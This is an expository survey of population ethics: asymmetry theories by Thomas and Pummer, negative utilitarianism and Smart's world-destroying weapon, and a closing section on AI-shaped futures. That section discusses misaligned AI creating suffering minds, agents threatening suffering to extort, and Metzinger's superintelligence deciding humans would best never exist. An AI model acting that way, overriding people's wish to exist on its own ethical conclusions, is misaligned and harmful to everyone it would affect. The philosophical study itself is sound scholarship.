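A critic could reject the second principle by arguing that a known victim never had a chance of a good life. Thomas answers with the philosopher Anna Mahtani's point that a person's chances depend on how we describe her. "The third child" may have an excellent chance of a good life while "the unlucky child" has none, even if they turn out to be the same child. Thomas sees no easy way to decide which description should count.

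The resulting Group-Level Asymmetry forbids creating a group whose average welfare would be negative, and permits but doesn't require creating one whose average would be positive. Good lives can offset bad ones but never outweigh them. In Mixed, the bad life is a reason of strength 4 to choose Empty. The good lives reduce that strength to zero but no further, so both futures are permissible. In Miserable, the good lives reduce the strength of the reason to choose Empty from 2,700 to 1,900, so choosing Miserable is still wrong.

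Versions of the theory differ on whether good lives can also offset losses to people who already exist. Adam could live alone at 10, or at 9 with two new people also at 9. "Hard" versions forbid the larger population because it makes Adam worse off, while "soft" versions permit it. Thomas finds it puzzling that new happiness could offset new misery but not a small loss to Adam. He leaves the matter open, though, because many people think it wrong to make existing people worse off in order to add more.

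Thomas applies four versions of his theory to a choice about the long-term future. Present people can leave things as they are, make a sacrifice to remove a small risk of extinction, or make the same sacrifice to replace a possible "drab" future with a great one. The drab future has as many people as the great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. Thomas assumes that the expected misery in those bad lives outweighs the sacrifice by present people. All four versions then forbid leaving things as they are and permit improving the drab future. Only the two soft versions also permit preventing extinction, and none of the four requires it. The theory therefore favours improving a degraded future much more strongly than preventing extinction.

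### Pummer's three claims

Thomas's reasons depend on how well a whole life goes, so he finds nothing to be said against creating Amy, with her 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer looks inside the life and makes three claims:

1. There is a requiring reason not to create a life insofar as it contains suffering, and more suffering makes the reason stronger.
2. There is no requiring reason to create a life insofar as it contains happiness.
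3. There is a permitting reason to create a life insofar as doing so brings about more happiness than the alternative.

Under a further rule, these reasons determine which acts are wrong by comparing each act with its alternatives one at a time. An act is wrong if and only if the requiring reasons favour at least one alternative overall and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to excuse choosing it over that alternative.

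With only the first two claims, it would be wrong to create Amy, because her suffering counts against creating her and nothing would offset it. This leads to what Pummer calls same-life anti-natalism, the view that if the only alternative is to create nobody, it is wrong to create anyone whose life contains any suffering, however happy she would be. He attributes the view to Benatar and finds it deeply implausible. The third claim avoids it, because 60 years of happiness are plausibly enough to excuse six months of suffering. Anyone who disagrees can change the example to include more happiness or less suffering, but Pummer warns that the more happiness we require to excuse a given amount of suffering, the closer we come to same-life anti-natalism.

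Suppose that one button creates two people. Albert would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and Zara would have six months of suffering and no happiness. The totals are the same as in Amy's life, but many people who would create Amy would refuse to press this button. Albert's happiness does not make up for Zara's suffering the way Amy's happiness makes up for her own.

One could therefore say that happiness excuses suffering only within the same life. But that leads to different-lives anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create any number of very happy people if one person with a barely miserable life must come with them. Pummer rejects this too. He thinks it would be permissible to press a button that would fill a distant planet with billions of very happy people and one person whose life was slightly worse than nothing. He agrees that happiness excuses suffering more readily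 within a life than across lives, but thinks it can sometimes do so across lives.

Pummer suspects that billions of very happy people could excuse even the creation of Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering, but doubts that any number of marginally happy people could. Philosophers call this pattern partial aggregation. Many people's claims can combine against one person's, but only if each claim is large enough to be relevant. A plain sum has no such limit, so if Zeke counted as −60 and each marginally happy person as +0.01, 6,001 of them would outweigh him.

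### A better child, and a broken toe

Pummer's third claim compares an act with a particular alternative, so an excuse for choosing the act over one option may not apply to another. Creating Amy becomes wrong if we could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness excuses creating her rather than nobody, but not rather than Bobby, who would be just as happy. This solves many non-identity cases without claiming that Amy would be better off as Bobby. It also blocks Mogensen's step from Hiroko's two-way choices to the three-way one, at least if the mildly happy child would suffer more than the gloriously happy one.

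Pummer thinks it is permissible to create the less happy of two children if neither would suffer at all. He suspects that readers who disagree have failed to imagine a life without even boredom or disappointment. Algander and Berndt Rasmussen's *Asymmetry and Non-Identity* (2019) had already separated cases of positive welfare from cases of negative welfare, noting that the two seem intuitively different.

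Someone could condemn creating the less happy child by setting a standard of adequate happiness and counting any shortfall as a complaint. Pummer counts Aaron's theory as one such view, and doubts the whole approach. He imagines that opening a fridge to get some watermelon would also create a person on a remote island who lives for one contented day and dies peacefully. A shortfall view would presumably forbid opening the fridge, which Pummer finds hard to believe. His doubts would also apply to condemning births in Oppressed merely because people there miss out on some of the goods of freedom.

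Pummer also needs an idea he calls silencing. Suppose a red button would prevent Fred, who already exists, from breaking his toe, and would also create Amy. Pummer thinks people would have to press it. But Amy's six months of suffering seem worse than a broken toe, so the requiring reasons apparently favour not pressing the button. Her happiness would excuse pressing it, but an excuse can't make pressing it a duty. Pummer argues that her happiness also weakens, or silences, the reason against creating her, so the reason to spare Fred's toe then requires people to press the button.

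Other people's happiness can excuse creating a miserable person, but his suffering still counts fully against any duty to create him.

### Applying both theories to the four futures

The table applies both theories to a straight choice between each future and Empty, with no effects on present people.

| Future | Happiness per unit of suffering | Average lifetime welfare | Thomas | Pummer |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
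| Mixed | 7.0 | 5.99 | Permissible | Plausibly permissible |
| Oppressed | 1.7 | 2.00 | Permissible | Depends on how much suffering happiness can excuse |
| Miserable | 0.5 | −1.90 | Wrong | Plausibly wrong |

In Mixed, nearly all the suffering belongs to people who have seven times as much happiness as suffering. The happiness of these 999 people has to justify creating the one miserable person, who has 5 units of suffering and 1 of happiness. That seems easier to justify than Zeke's 60 years of suffering, although Mixed also has only 999 happy people rather than billions.

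In Miserable, 900 people have four times as much suffering as happiness, and only 100 people do well. If the fortunate people were at +28 instead of +8, the average would rise to 0.1 and Thomas would permit the future, but Pummer need not. Suppose a unit of happiness excuses a unit of suffering in the same life. The 900 people then have 2,700 units of suffering that their own happiness doesn't excuse, and the fortunate hundred have a surplus of 2,800 units of happiness. If happiness excuses even 5 per cent less suffering in other people's lives than in one's own, that surplus is not enough. Pummer's theory therefore allows a theorist concerned mainly for the 900 to reject this future, which Horton's rule did not.

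Everyone in Oppressed has 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Creating them is permissible if one unit of happiness is enough to excuse one unit of suffering, but wrong if it takes two. Amy's life has 120 times as much happiness as suffering, so agreeing about her does not settle whether it is permissible to create the people in Oppressed. Pummer allows complaints to depend on more than welfare, such as whether an act leaves someone worse off than others. One could treat domination similarly, which would raise the amount of happiness needed.

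The verdict is much clearer if people could bring about Free instead. Suppose each person there had 7 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Free would contain less suffering and more happiness than Oppressed, so nothing could justify choosing Oppressed. This holds even if entirely different people would live in each future, a case in which Roberts's principles gave no verdict. The possibility of Miserable made it wrong to choose Free on Meacham's theory, but it doesn't here, because Miserable has more suffering and less happiness than Free.

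Empty remains permissible in these cases because people who never exist cannot supply a requiring reason against it, but effects on present people can change this. Suppose bringing about Mixed would spare the last generation 50 units of suffering in old age without making them worse off in any other way. Without silencing, the 1,004 units of suffering in Mixed would outweigh this benefit, and people could let humanity die out. With silencing, the fortunate people's happiness could remove the reasons against creating them, leaving at most the miserable person's 5 units of suffering to weigh against the benefit. If a unit of suffering counts equally for everyone, people would then have a duty to bring about Mixed. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that it comes from the happiness of possible future people.

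These verdicts apply to acts and do not settle how to rank futures. Thomas suggests combining his theory with a utilitarian ranking, so that people may choose a worse future when a better one would only add happy lives. The soft versions of his theory always permit the option with the highest expected total welfare, but they also permit others.

The theories also don't license killing to prevent a bad future. Pummer recognises a requiring reason not to allow lives that contain suffering, so people who could prevent Miserable have a reason to do so even if others would create it. But they would still have to weigh that reason against the objections of anyone they would harm by preventing it.

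### Two explanations of the asymmetry

A sceptic may suspect that Pummer has only renamed the asymmetry, since he holds that complaints can generate requirements but gratitude can't. Pummer replies that many people already think about wrongness this way. Frick and Bader look for deeper explanations of the asymmetry.

Frick argues that earlier theories changed whose welfare counts when they should have changed how it counts. One such theory, actualism, counts only the welfare of people who actually come to exist. Suppose an agent must create either J, who will be in agony for 25 years, or K, who will be in agony for 50. If she creates J, only J's agony counts, so she should have created K, and the reverse holds if she creates K. Actualism therefore implies that she acts wrongly whatever she does, although creating J is plainly the better choice.

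In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) holds that reasons to benefit people, and the value of their welfare, are conditional on their existence. He compares these reasons to reasons of justice, which are reasons for people to treat one another justly but not to create more people so that there will be more just treatment. He presents the account as a middle way between narrow person-affecting theories and theories that promote total welfare.

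The idea also applies to miserable lives if the reason has the form "see to it that, if this person exists, her life is worth living". As with Narveson's duty to relieve suffering, an agent can comply by creating nobody. For choices between creating one happy child and creating a different one, Frick adds a principle that favours the child whose life would better meet the standard. Pummer objects that this principle goes beyond any objection a person could raise on her own behalf, because the less happy child has no complaint.

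In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise Frick's account but consider it more plausible than its predecessors. Aaron (2022) disputes a central inference, arguing that even if people should help others for those others' own sakes, it doesn't follow that there is no reason to create a happy person.

Mixed poses another difficulty, which is Sikora's problem again. Judged by conditional reasons, Mixed has one failure and Empty has none, because the happy people's lives merely meet a standard that would also have been met if they had never existed. Frick answers by appealing to the value of humanity, while Pummer holds that the happy lives themselves provide permitting reasons for choosing Mixed.

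In *The asymmetry*, Bader explains why such theories have persistent difficulties. If we can compare a person's existence with her non-existence, a miserable life is worse than none, so there is a reason not to create it, but a happy life is better than none, so there is a reason to create it. If we can't compare them, both reasons disappear. McMahan found this problem in Narveson's account. Impersonal theories, which let lives add value to the world itself, therefore generate too many reasons, while person-affecting theories generate too few. Bader thinks it is easier to supply a missing reason than to explain away one that follows from a theory of value.

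He derives the missing reason by considering a life in which every year would be bad. Such a life would be better if it ended after 40 years instead of 60, better still after 20, and so on without limit. An ideal agent who cut the life short whenever that would improve it could never let it begin, so creating it is inconsistent with responding properly to the reasons she would have afterwards. Creating a happy life involves no such inconsistency, and although it may be better for that life to continue, that gives nobody a reason to start it.

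A life that begins well and then turns bad is harder to assess, because ending it too early would lose the good part. Bader's amended test compares each shorter version with the full life. If the miserable person in Mixed had all her happiness first, her welfare would rise to +1 before falling to −4. Every shorter version would still be better than the full life, so the test would still count against creating her, considered alone.

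Bader's ranking of futures is more limited than his account of wrongness because, in his view, two outcomes are comparable only if they contain the same number of people. He could compare Mixed, Oppressed and Miserable with one another, but none of them with Empty.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley argues in "A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views" (2024) that every view that permits but does not require people to create happy lives faces problems. Suppose an agent can create Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at welfare level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, since neither child could complain. Wide views require the agent to create Bobby if she creates anyone.

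Thornley challenges narrow views by adding an option in which both children exist, each at 49 with the numbers he used against Horton. A narrow view might still permit creating Amy alone at 1, although she could have had 49 and Bobby could have had a good life too. It might permit creating both, although Bobby could have had 100. Or it might permit only creating Bobby alone at 100. In that case, adding an option that is wrong to choose makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

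Thomas and Pummer can both accept the last verdict. If none of these lives contains suffering, Amy's complaint counts decisively against leaving her at 1 when she could have had 49. Bobby's complaint then counts decisively against creating both children, because their combined 98 is less than the 100 he could have had alone. Creating Bobby alone is therefore the only permissible way to create anyone. As in Patten's objection to Meacham, Amy's complaint depends on an option the agent may not take. But the result is easier to accept here, because the theory still permits the agent to create someone with an excellent life instead of requiring her to create nobody.

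Pummer's rule has more difficulty with cycles. Suppose the options are Amy at 100 with Bobby at 50, Bobby at 100 with Carley at 50, and Carley at 100 with Amy at 50. In each option, the person at 50 has a complaint, because they could have had 100 in another. If those complaints were decisive, every option would be wrong. Pummer suggests that the complaints might cancel out, that permitting reasons might balance them, or that an agent might choose the option that loses by the least. Thomas borrows a method from voting theory that rules out an option only if the chain of reasons leading from it to some alternative is stronger than any chain leading back. His method permits all three options.

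Thornley challenges wide views by splitting the choice in two. An agent first decides whether to create Amy at welfare level 1, and later whether to create Bobby at level 100. If she creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby, she produces the outcome that a wide view forbids in a single choice. If the view permits both decisions, it makes wrongness depend on whether she decides once or twice. If it forbids the second, having Amy has given her a duty to create another happy person. If it forbids the first, her plan not to have Bobby has made it wrong to have Amy, whose life would be worth living.

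Pummer's theory faces this problem whenever the children differ in how much they would suffer. It forbids creating Amy in place of an equally happy Bobby who wouldn't suffer, but it allows a parent who considers each child separately to have Amy and then decline to have Bobby. Pummer could judge the parent's whole plan, but then she would sometimes be required to have Bobby once she has had Amy. Or he could judge each decision by the options available at the time and accept that the order of decisions matters. It is odd for one child's birth to create a duty to have another, even though earlier acts, such as promises, often change what people owe.

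Thornley thinks the dilemma supports doing more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century. That conclusion depends on what the future would be like if humanity survived, since even a total utilitarian ranks Empty above Miserable.

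## Suffering-focused ethics and the charge that it favours an empty world, 1958 to the present

On Pummer's theory, happiness can excuse suffering, but the philosopher Karl Popper had already denied that happiness can make up for suffering. In the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he published in 1945 and later revised, Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's pain by someone else's pleasure. He proposed minimising avoidable suffering instead of maximising happiness. Philosophers now call a view "suffering-focused" if it prioritises preventing suffering over creating happiness. Critics have long charged that such views favour a world with nobody in it.

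### Smart's painless weapon

R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), gave Popper's principle its name and its best-known objection. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Popper's principle would therefore give the ruler a duty to use it, yet almost anyone would call the act wicked. Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could explain why by pointing to the happiness in the lives the weapon would destroy.

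He made the same point about single killings. If only suffering counts, a painless death benefits the victim, and even a slightly painful one might, since a quick stabbing would cause less suffering than the toothache and illness most people have ahead of them. A state could license murders to keep them from spreading misery among the survivors.

The problem predates Smart. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who in 1955 raised it against his own theory that no good can counterbalance certain evils.

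Popper probably never held the theory that Smart attacked. As Ord explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper was looking for practical principles of public policy, and reducing suffering was one of three, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. A ruler who blew up the world would presumably count as a tyrant. Smart anticipated this defence and replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead. His brother J. J. C. Smart later argued that a charitable reader would not take Popper for a negative utilitarian, and Mogensen notes that Popper rejected that reading.

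Mogensen says that few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously, but he still finds something compelling in Popper's idea that we must respond to suffering in a way that we need not respond to the mere absence of pleasure.

### Counting suffering without counting complaints

Negative utilitarianism ranks one outcome as worse than another if it contains more total suffering. As a theory of right action, it holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering. Knutsson calls this the strong form. Weak forms also give weight to happiness, but less than to suffering. The table compares the strong form, a weak form that counts each unit of suffering twice, and the additive asymmetry.

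| Future | Total suffering | Additive asymmetry | Happiness minus twice the suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed | 1,004 | −4 | 4,986 |
| Oppressed | 3,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable | 3,700 | −2,700 | −5,600 |

Ranked by suffering alone, Empty comes first and Mixed comes above Oppressed, because people in Oppressed suffer three times as much as most people in Mixed. The additive asymmetry ranks Mixed below Oppressed. But negative utilitarianism counts only the suffering in Oppressed, not the domination. If the rulers gave their subjects a drug that cut each person's suffering from 3 units to 1, the total would fall to 1,000, and Oppressed would rank just above Mixed even though the rulers still dominated their subjects.

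The theory's ranking also does not depend on there being victims in Horton's or Podgorski's sense. The miserable person in Mixed accounts for only 5 of its 1,004 units of suffering, and people with good lives account for the other 999. If her life were as good as everyone else's, nobody in Mixed could complain of having been created, but the total would still be 1,000 units and Empty would still rank higher.

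The two approaches differ more sharply over killing. Suppose a thousand living people each have 7 units of happiness and 1 of suffering ahead of them. Smart's weapon would prevent 1,000 units of suffering, and strong negative utilitarianism gives no weight to the 7,000 units of happiness lost. Podgorski's measure gives each person a complaint of strength 6 against the ruler, or 6,000 in all. Complaint theories count the loss to the people killed, though they can still favour killing when it would prevent enough future misery, as they did for Koehler's council.

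The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects to the strong form of negative utilitarianism with a case that involves no killing. The choice is between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one has a brief toothache. The theory requires creating nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Mogensen points out that negative utilitarians could use happiness to break ties, so that a happy world without any pain would be better than an empty one. The world with the toothache would still be worse than an empty one.

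Weak forms of suffering-focused ethics avoid this result. Mixed ranks above Empty unless a unit of suffering counts about seven times as much as a unit of happiness. Oppressed falls below Empty once that ratio passes five to three.

### Fehige on satisfied preferences

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, reached a similar position by considering what people want. He assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He then argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the doctrine that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, giving a thirsty man a drink does him a favour, but not if the giver made him thirsty first. The doctrine resembles Narveson's slogan, with satisfied preferences in place of happiness.

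A world without people or other creatures that want things contains no frustrated preferences. On Fehige's doctrine, it is therefore as good as a world in which everyone gets everything they want, and better than any world in which somebody does not. Empty would thus rank above Mixed, Oppressed and Miserable if each contained even one unmet desire, as any actual society would.

Antifrustrationism can provide a more direct reason to condemn domination than a theory about pain can. A woman in Oppressed who wants to be free has a frustrated preference even if captivity never hurts her. But in one of Ord's "desired" dystopias, where most people support the system, her rulers might have trained her not to want freedom, and antifrustrationists would then have less to object to.

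It also avoids Broome's objection to exact neutrality, because adding a person leaves a world's value unchanged only if that person is completely satisfied. But this leads to the sadistic conclusion, which was also a problem for Broome's own theory. Adding eleven people whose lives are contented except for one unit of frustration each would be worse than adding one person with ten units and nothing to offset them.

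It is less clear whether using Smart's weapon would be right under antifrustrationism. Most people strongly want to go on living, and the ruler would frustrate that wish in everyone. But he would also prevent every frustration that they and their descendants would otherwise have had, and over enough generations those could add up to more. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory as a basis for benevolence. He thought two versions based on preferences deserved further study, though they turn out not to differ fundamentally from classical utilitarianism.

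### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Many suffering-focused writers are less concerned with toothaches than with severe suffering. In a 2024 introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding say their main concern is severe suffering, such as that of someone whose whole family has just been murdered. Both doubt that anything has positive value in itself, but their argument does not depend on this doubt. Even if happiness has such value, they think preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating happiness.

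Some proponents of suffering-focused ethics argue that relieving suffering is more urgent than increasing pleasure. A starving person needs help now, while someone whose life is free of problems has no comparable need for more intense pleasure. These proponents also appeal to the judgement of the person who suffers. Someone in unbearable pain may not consent to it and may judge that no good could make up for it. She can then reject any claim that the outcome is desirable overall. Failing to create happiness leaves nobody in that position.

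This reasoning resembles a victim-based theory, except that the complaint need not concern a whole life. Dax Cowart, who lived well after his burns but denied that his later life had been worth the treatment, could make such a complaint. On Horton and Podgorski's view, nothing in his case would count against creating him, provided that his lifetime welfare was positive.

Lukas Gloor gives related reasons in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), including the intuition that nothing can counterbalance suffering as bad as torture. In *Tranquilism* (2017), he adds the theory that a moment is as good as it can be for someone if she has no craving for it to change, so quiet contentment is no worse than intense pleasure. He limits the theory to experiences and allows that other things may matter, such as people's goals in life. The theory gives no reason to fill an empty world with contented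 people, but it doesn't by itself rule out other reasons to do so.

Lifetime totals leave out information needed to rank the four futures on these moderate views. The 5 units of suffering in Mixed's miserable life might be decades of dull pain or a few days of torture. If they are torture, Mixed ranks below Empty however many other people are happy. If they are dull pain, the 999 good lives may be enough to make Mixed better than Empty. Oppressed could rank above or below Mixed, depending on how cruel its rulers are.

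The moderate views answer Hurka's toothache example, but they do little to change the verdict on Holtug's world of billions, because a population that large will almost certainly include somebody in agony. Also, wherever the threshold for extreme suffering is set, a vast amount of happiness could make up for a million cases of suffering just below it but not for one just above it.

Knutsson and Vinding discuss a version of Hurka's objection in which five people live well for each miserable person. They reply that it may well be right not to create such a world, and that rival theories have worse implications in equally abstract cases. They also doubt that such hypothetical choices reveal much about real priorities, since nobody can create worlds to specification, and any real attempt would carry serious risks and use resources that could relieve extreme suffering. This last reply is the weakest,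 because humanity's survival is a real prospect with roughly the same structure, in which both happy and miserable people will exist.

### Killing everyone, and replacing everyone

In his 2019 paper, Knutsson replies to Smart by arguing that traditional utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, face charges at least as serious as those against negative utilitarians. He does not try to show that killing everyone could never be right on a negative utilitarian view.

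The philosopher Dale Jamieson described one of these in 1984. A total utilitarian seems unable to object to killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people would take their place. Knutsson adds that the new beings need only have slightly more welfare in total, and that the people killed might be living in a paradise without suffering. Suppose again that a thousand people each have 7 units of happiness and 1 of suffering ahead. If killing them made room for 10,000 people who lived as people do in Oppressed, total welfare would rise from 6,000 to 20,000, and the total utilitarian would have to approve. Suffering would also rise, from 1,000 units to 30,000, so a negative utilitarian would prefer to let the first group live.

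Knutsson thinks killing people to create more happiness is worse than killing them to prevent suffering. He compares the latter to putting down an injured animal, or to a police officer shooting someone who is about to murder others. These comparisons do not fit Smart's case very well. Unlike the animal, which has little but pain ahead of it, most of the ruler's victims have years of life that they want, and unlike the would-be murderer, they threaten nobody.

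A traditional utilitarian can also repeat Smart's own answer. In the case he described, where nobody would replace the dead, traditional utilitarianism condemns the weapon if the lives it would end are good on the whole, while negative utilitarianism condemns it only if something would cause even more suffering afterwards. Knutsson replies that the claim that one theory favours killing in fewer situations is unclear unless someone specifies how to count them. This is a fair point, but the two theories still disagree about the case that made the objection famous.

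His comparison is most useful against philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism for this reason and then adopt total utilitarianism. He expects it to apply also to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and to some theories that also value beauty or courage. It has less force against contractualists, who condemn both killings because the people killed could object to them.

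### What human extinction would leave behind

Mogensen points out that Smart's argument is not strictly valid once animals are counted, because Smart's weapon kills only human beings. Smart came close to seeing the problem, since he calls his "world-exploder" a saviour of the animals too. He should have supposed that the weapon would kill every creature that can suffer.

The suffering of farm animals gives negative utilitarians some reason to welcome human extinction. Knutsson cites the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who rated the lives of animals on American farms from −10 to 10. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and Shields gave them −7, but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields −8.

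Many wild animal species have large numbers of young, most of which die early, and Knutsson thinks wild animals generally fare badly. Without people, they would have more room and nobody to relieve their suffering. Even if all sentient life died, it could evolve again and perhaps spread through space. But human extinction would prevent people from carrying suffering beyond Earth. An attempt to end humanity with advanced AI, however, could leave far more suffering beings than it removed. Knutsson concludes that neither negative nor traditional utilitarians can easily say whether killing everyone would ever be the best available act.

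Adding animals to the example could change the ranking. Suppose animals would suffer 5,000 units in Empty but only 3,000 in Mixed, because people there look after them. Mixed would then contain 4,004 units of suffering in total and would rank above Empty. Oppressed, with the same care for animals, would contain 6,000 and would still rank below Empty.

### The best possible world, without being good

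Knutsson (2023) states the ranking more directly in *My moral view*. He holds that an empty world is the best possible world and that adding people to a barren planet would not improve it. In his view, lives and experiences can be more or less flawed, but nothing is better than the absence of flaws. He declines to call an empty world good because he distrusts words like "good" and "positive". He prefers comparisons, such as that a world with suffering is worse than an empty one.

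On the EA Forum, a reader of Knutsson's essay objected that few people think happiness is worthless in itself, and that most can easily name experiences they consider good. Another reader answered that Knutsson doesn't deny that a happy person is better off than an unhappy one. For Knutsson, making people happier means reducing problems such as loneliness, boredom and discontent. This makes the view less strange as a guide to treating people who exist, but it still gives a happy life no advantage over never having lived.

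Holtug objected to the ranking, so refusing the word "good" does little to answer him. Knutsson's separation of ranking from duty matters more. He doubts that anyone needs a general theory of right action and holds that an act with better results can still be wrong, for instance because it is deceitful. He regards honesty and consideration as basic to morality, not as means of reducing suffering. He also counts confinement, degradation and humiliation as bad in themselves, so he can object to Oppressed on grounds that the suffering totals leave out.

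### Reasons against violence

Strong negative utilitarians cannot appeal to honesty or rights as ends in themselves, so their reasons against violence have to come from its effects. Knutsson argues that people with unusual values have strong tactical reasons to compromise, since this improves their chances of achieving what matters most to them. Because many others care about happiness, a negative utilitarian should even promote it when this requires little sacrifice. The same reasons apply to traditional utilitarians.

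He also describes an argument for agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do elsewhere. If such an agent killed everyone on Earth for the sake of her values, she should expect more agents like her to do terrible things for theirs. In a large enough universe, those acts could matter more than any suffering she prevented.

Some utilitarians reply to cases like Smart's that people do the most good if they acquire firm habits against killing. Knutsson finds this reply inadequate because the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, and a president or dictator might do more good without such habits.

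Magnus Vinding has argued against aiming for extinction since at least 2015, when he published a book subtitled *Why Negative Utilitarians Should Not Aim for Extinction*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes his case for cooperation among altruists and an essay that calls the overlap between antinatalism and reducing suffering "a case of suspicious convergence". In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding suggests that people who cannot predict the long-term effects of their actions can still cultivate compassion and get better at reducing suffering. He supports this partly by asking what sort of society people would want to live in.

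These considerations apply to anyone who might act in the real world, where plans fail and other people respond. They are weaker in Smart's example, where the ruler is certain to succeed. After the explosion, there would be nobody left to cooperate with and no future in which tyranny could do harm, so only the argument about similar agents elsewhere would still apply.

Knutsson and Vinding point out that some suffering-focused views can still condemn the ruler. Some include rights that protect a person's life and autonomy. Others treat death as bad for the person who dies, perhaps because it thwarts her wish to live or interrupts her projects, so a peaceful and voluntary end to suffering would be better than a violent one. These considerations don't change the comparison between futures when nobody has to die to bring one about. If the last generation freely chose to have no children, and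 animals fared the same either way, Knutsson would have to rank the resulting empty world above Mixed, while a weak negative utilitarian who counted suffering double would rank it below.

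## Applying the rankings to futures shaped by advanced AI, 2003 to 2026

Humanity is unlikely to die out through everyone freely choosing not to have children. Extinction caused by advanced AI would probably involve killing. AI could also leave people alive in a future like Oppressed or Miserable, or create large numbers of artificial minds that suffer. Anyone applying a victim-based theory has to compare these outcomes, in which the lives of present people may differ greatly.

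### How an AI future could go badly

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Empty fits the first part of the definition, and Oppressed and Miserable could fit the second, but the definition does not rank the three.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object to this grouping in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They argue that many value systems do not treat extinction as the worst outcome, and they use the term "suffering risks" for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. One of their examples is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, which they count as a suffering risk but not an existential one. That future would have ten billion happy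 beings for each unhappy one, a far better ratio than in Mixed, but the additive asymmetry would still rank it below Empty.

Althaus and Gloor describe how a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could cause such suffering without malice. It might build factories, fleets of robot workers and simulations of Earth's history. Even if some of these contained minds that could suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering would create them for a slight advantage. In a conflict, one side might also threaten to create suffering to extort something from a more compassionate opponent. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls suffering "incidental" when it is a side effect of other goals and "agential" when someone causes it on purpose. Kaj Sotala and Gloor discuss further possibilities in "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering"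 (2017).

Some of the victims might be digital minds, which are digital systems that have experiences. Saad and Bradley argue in *Digital suffering* that the risk of such minds suffering is a high-stakes moral problem, and that it is very hard to know what, if anything, a digital system experiences. They propose a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent. Saad's summary, also titled *Digital Suffering* (2023), describes it as a way to learn about the experiences of future digital minds and prevent their suffering.

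If digital minds count as persons, one whose life is not worth living has the same complaint about being created as Zeke does. A digital worker designed to be content to serve is a harder case. Its life may be worth living, and a mind with a different design might not have been the same individual, so under theories based on welfare, it has no complaint about being created. The designers would still violate Kavka's rule against creating people merely as a means, and the rule would apply to nearly every mind in an economy run on such workers.

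### Metzinger's benevolent machine

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligent AI that favours an empty world out of kindness. It far exceeds human ability in every domain, and people accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts. It respects their interests and the values they originally gave it, so it is not misaligned.

The AI studies human minds and learns that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. It finds that biological creatures almost never have lives in which the good even balances the bad. It also concludes that people implicitly value reducing suffering more than increasing happiness. It knows that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence", so it decides that future self-conscious beings on Earth would best never exist.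 People cannot accept this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a deep tendency to do almost anything to keep existing.

Metzinger wants to show that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons. He does not predict that the scenario will happen or assign it a probability. It differs from the usual worry that an AI will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The example does not assume that there are objective moral facts, since the AI only tries to make people's existing values consistent.

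The AI's preference for Empty depends largely on its empirical findings. If almost every life falls below zero, a total utilitarian would also prefer Empty, as in the comparison with Miserable. The moral priority of suffering matters more if the future would resemble Mixed, where nearly everyone has a good life. Metzinger leaves open whether his AI would give that priority absolute or only relative weight.

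Metzinger also admits that the premise about how much creatures suffer could be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might improve human lives, and the AI might help redesign human brains so that good experiences outweighed bad ones, but wild animals would still suffer. He has long called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, partly because copying a suffering mind could multiply its suffering many times.

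In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor finds existence bias plausible but thinks the thought experiment leaves out a crucial step. There is no single correct way to teach an AI ethics, so its designers have to decide what counts as a person's values. If the AI infers values from people's choices, it will never conclude that their wish to exist is a bias. If it works out what people would want after reflection, the answer depends on how the designers tell it to resolve inconsistencies. People could even rule out in advance any result that treats their wish to keep existing as a mistake.

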